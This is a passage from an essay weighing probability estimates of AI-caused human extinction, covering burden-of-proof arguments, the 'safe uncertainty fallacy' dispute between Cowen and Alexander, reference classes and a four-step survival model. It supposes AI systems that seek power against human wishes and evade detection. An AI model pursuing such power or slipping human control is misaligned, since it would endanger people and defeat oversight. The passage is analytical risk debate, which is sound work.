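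They add that nobody can know for sure whether the estimates are too high. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%. If the true figure is one in a million, that estimate is 3,800 times too high, whereas it can't be more than about 263 times too low, because no probability exceeds 100%. There is therefore more room for overestimation as a ratio, but far more room for underestimation when the error is measured in lives. An estimate of 0.38% implies 30 million expected deaths, so it can overstate the expected toll by at most that many but could understate it by billions.

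Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect overestimates of the risk. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These are good reasons to distrust an average of such people's opinions. But correcting for bias improves an estimate only if it contained some information to begin with. If forecasters' figures are merely feelings, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the correction won't make them informative. The same forecasters had also underestimated AI progress, which may be a bias in the other direction.

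Aryeh Englander raised the general objection in a comment on the essay's site, then called AI Snake Oil. He accepted that the forecasts are unreliable and that there are no good reference classes, but asked whether the uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides. He wondered how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. He said it was equally unclear to him that restrictions were right. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high.

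His objection to the claim about restrictions needs a qualification. A doctor can know that smoking raises a patient's risk of cancer without knowing how high the risk is, and Narayanan and Kapoor could likewise know that restrictions raise the risk from AI. But the doctor has studies comparing smokers with non-smokers. To make the claim about superintelligent AI, Narayanan and Kapoor would need a causal theory of how people might lose control of it, a theory they criticize forecasters for lacking.

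### Who carries the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote why they scrutinize high estimates of the risk and not low ones. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They also treat them as out of scope, because the people using high estimates to argue for limiting freedom are the ones who must justify their figures. They write that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

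The economist Tyler Cowen takes a similar view in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). He holds that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom because of an uncertain risk.

This is mainly a claim about political legitimacy. A criminal court puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, so a jury that thinks the defendant is 60% likely to be guilty should acquit. The acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent, and an insurer or employer who later assesses the same person may reasonably reach a different view. Similarly, a legislature could decline to restrict AI because nobody has justified the 10%, but that lack of justification would give it no grounds for telling the public that the risk is small.

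Even as a political principle, the rule has exceptions. A company must show regulators that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, although this limits the company's freedom and delays treatment for patients. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say that regulators have long experience of harmful drugs and reliable ways to test for them. But someone who thinks AI companies are exposing people to a danger they never accepted could argue that the drug rule is the better model. Price's argument about the *Challenger* launch leads to the same conclusion.

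If the burden of proof were a claim about evidence, it would mean that catastrophe is unlikely until someone shows otherwise. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, calls this "null hypothesis football", because one side assumes there is no risk until someone proves there is, and the other can just as easily assume there is a risk until someone disproves it. Justifying either assumption as a belief, and not only as a rule for deciding, requires a reason to think it is usually right.

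### Whether new things are safe by default

The best argument for treating the two sides differently is that we have reason to assume safety. People have introduced countless new things, and none has ended humanity. Any detailed disaster scenario is also improbable, since every detail could turn out otherwise.

Cowen made a version of this argument in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use knew what changes they would bring, and that nobody can predict the effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including the one in which AI kills everyone. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he also supported AI safety research and had funded some of it.

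Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He defined the fallacy as arguing that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. To test Cowen's reasoning, he imagined that astronomers see an alien starship approaching Earth. Somebody could list 100 things the aliens might want, such as trade, religious converts or a chance to study us, and conclude that the chance they kill everyone is only 1%. But the items on such a list are not equally likely, and its writer can lower the estimate just by adding harmless ones. Even if Cowen is right that every specific future is unlikely, the risk depends on how many of them end badly. If there were 100 equally likely futures and 30 ended in catastrophe, the risk would be 30%.

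Alexander also considered the argument from past inventions. None of the roughly 100 major inventions since the start of farming has killed off humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. He answered with the roughly dozen times that a more intelligent species of human-like ape succeeded an earlier one, and claimed that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. That overstates the fossil evidence, since some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones. But his example still shows that "new things in general" is a reference class too. Its advocates have to explain why superhuman AI belongs in it, and they can't consistently do that while also claiming that AI resembles nothing in the past.

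The conclusion is very sensitive to doubts about which reference class AI belongs to. Suppose new things in general carry a negligible risk of catastrophe, and superhuman AI carries a 10% risk if it does not belong with them.

| Credence that AI belongs with new things in general | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 99.999% | one in a million |

Even a sceptic who rejects the 10% as arbitrary and uses 0.1% instead would need to be 99.9% sure that AI belongs with new things in general to put the probability of catastrophe at one in a million. The record of new things can therefore justify a figure much lower than 10%, but it justifies a negligible one only if one is almost certain that AI is like the rest. A person who calls AI unprecedented has little basis for that certainty, because the prior matters more as the past cases become less similar.

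Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* records Cowen's response to Alexander and Alexander's reply. Cowen complained that Alexander had misrepresented him and ignored his main point, that the change is coming anyway. He had written in his original post that there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose, and that if America waits, China may build the technology instead. Alexander compared this to climate change, where another country's refusal to stop burning coal is a real obstacle but not a reason to give up.

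Cowen's complaint is fair, because a person can believe that AI is unstoppable without believing that it is safe. But in the same post he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that AI could help with other threats to humanity. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, those predictions are as doubtful as the predictions of doom.

### Reliable news that aliens are coming

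Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined that we received very reliable but vague information that aliens would arrive in 20 years. We would have no reference class for the event and no theory of what the aliens would do, but few people would conclude there was nothing to worry about. The reader added that if we could roughly choose the aliens' goals, choosing well would be worth a great deal of effort, perhaps even half a per cent of American GDP if there were a reasonable method.

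In Narayanan and Kapoor's alien example, somebody announces a landing with no evidence that aliens are on their way. This is a fair comparison for a claim, made without evidence about how fast AI is improving, that superhuman AI will arrive by a certain date. In the reader's example, the arrival is a given and the question is what happens next, which is closer to what people who already expect superhuman AI disagree about.

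The example is persuasive partly because it brings a reference class to mind. People know what happened to many societies when better-armed strangers arrived, and they group the aliens with those strangers rather than with the printing press. So the example shows that people stop assuming a new thing is safe when it has goals and abilities of its own, but not that arriving aliens or superhuman AI would probably be deadly.

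The reader who proposed it thought that the risk from AI was low, perhaps 1 in 10,000. The reader multiplied credences for five steps, from building human-level AI to the failure of any friendly AI to stop a hostile one, and got a little under 1%. The reader then lowered the estimate because the argument resembled the thinking of doomsday cults and because detailed long-range predictions have a poor record. These two comparisons reduce the estimate by a factor of about 90, so they matter more than any of the five steps. Both are reference classes, and they are as open to challenge as the comparison with mammoths.

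### Confident predictions of doom

The argument also counts against people who are sure of a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A 99% chance of doom implies a 1% chance of survival, and no record of similar cases supports that figure any better than a 1% chance of doom.

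Like people who assume that new things are safe, people who expect doom rely on a default assumption. One reader told the person who proposed the alien example that most arrangements of atoms are not humans, so someone with no idea how the world will be arranged should expect humans to disappear. But by that reasoning, humans should have disappeared after every previous invention too. As with the list of alien motives, the answer depends on what people choose to count.

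Yudkowsky would reply that he reasons from causes rather than from a reference class. That can justify a probability if the causal theory is good enough. On Marginal Revolution in April 2023, Cowen asked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high. He argued that if the chance were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, though he accepted that the lack of such a paper did not prove the claims wrong. Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, agreed that the field had neglected formal papers but doubted that a model would help much. He wanted to establish that AI systems seeking power against human wishes was a credible hypothesis, which would make it a priority to investigate whether its probability was 10% or 90%. That seems right as a reason for research, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 90%.

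Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a model that people on either side can use. They assume that AI will destroy humanity unless one of four things happens: technical barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough, people ban the dangerous research, the AI's goals do not require our destruction, or people can reliably detect and stop dangerous systems. Vredenburgh notes that this moves the burden of proof to those who are confident of survival.

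The chance of destruction is then the chance that all four fail. If each has an even chance of failing, assuming the earlier ones have failed, the result is 6.25%. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million must believe that each would work about 97% of the time, even after the earlier ones had failed, while someone who puts it at 99% must give each only about a 0.25% chance of working. Both extremes therefore require very confident inputs, which the model does not provide.

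Assuming destruction is no more neutral than assuming survival. Somebody who listed ten ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, would get a risk of about 0.1%, just as adding steps to Carlsmith's chain can lower his estimate. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no view about the four possibilities should estimate a higher risk than it first appears, because of how the possibilities relate to one another. Vredenburgh adds that technical barriers might not save us if the danger builds gradually. Less capable AI could spread through many connected institutions and weaken them, much as banks ran down their reserves before a financial crisis, until a single shock caused a collapse.
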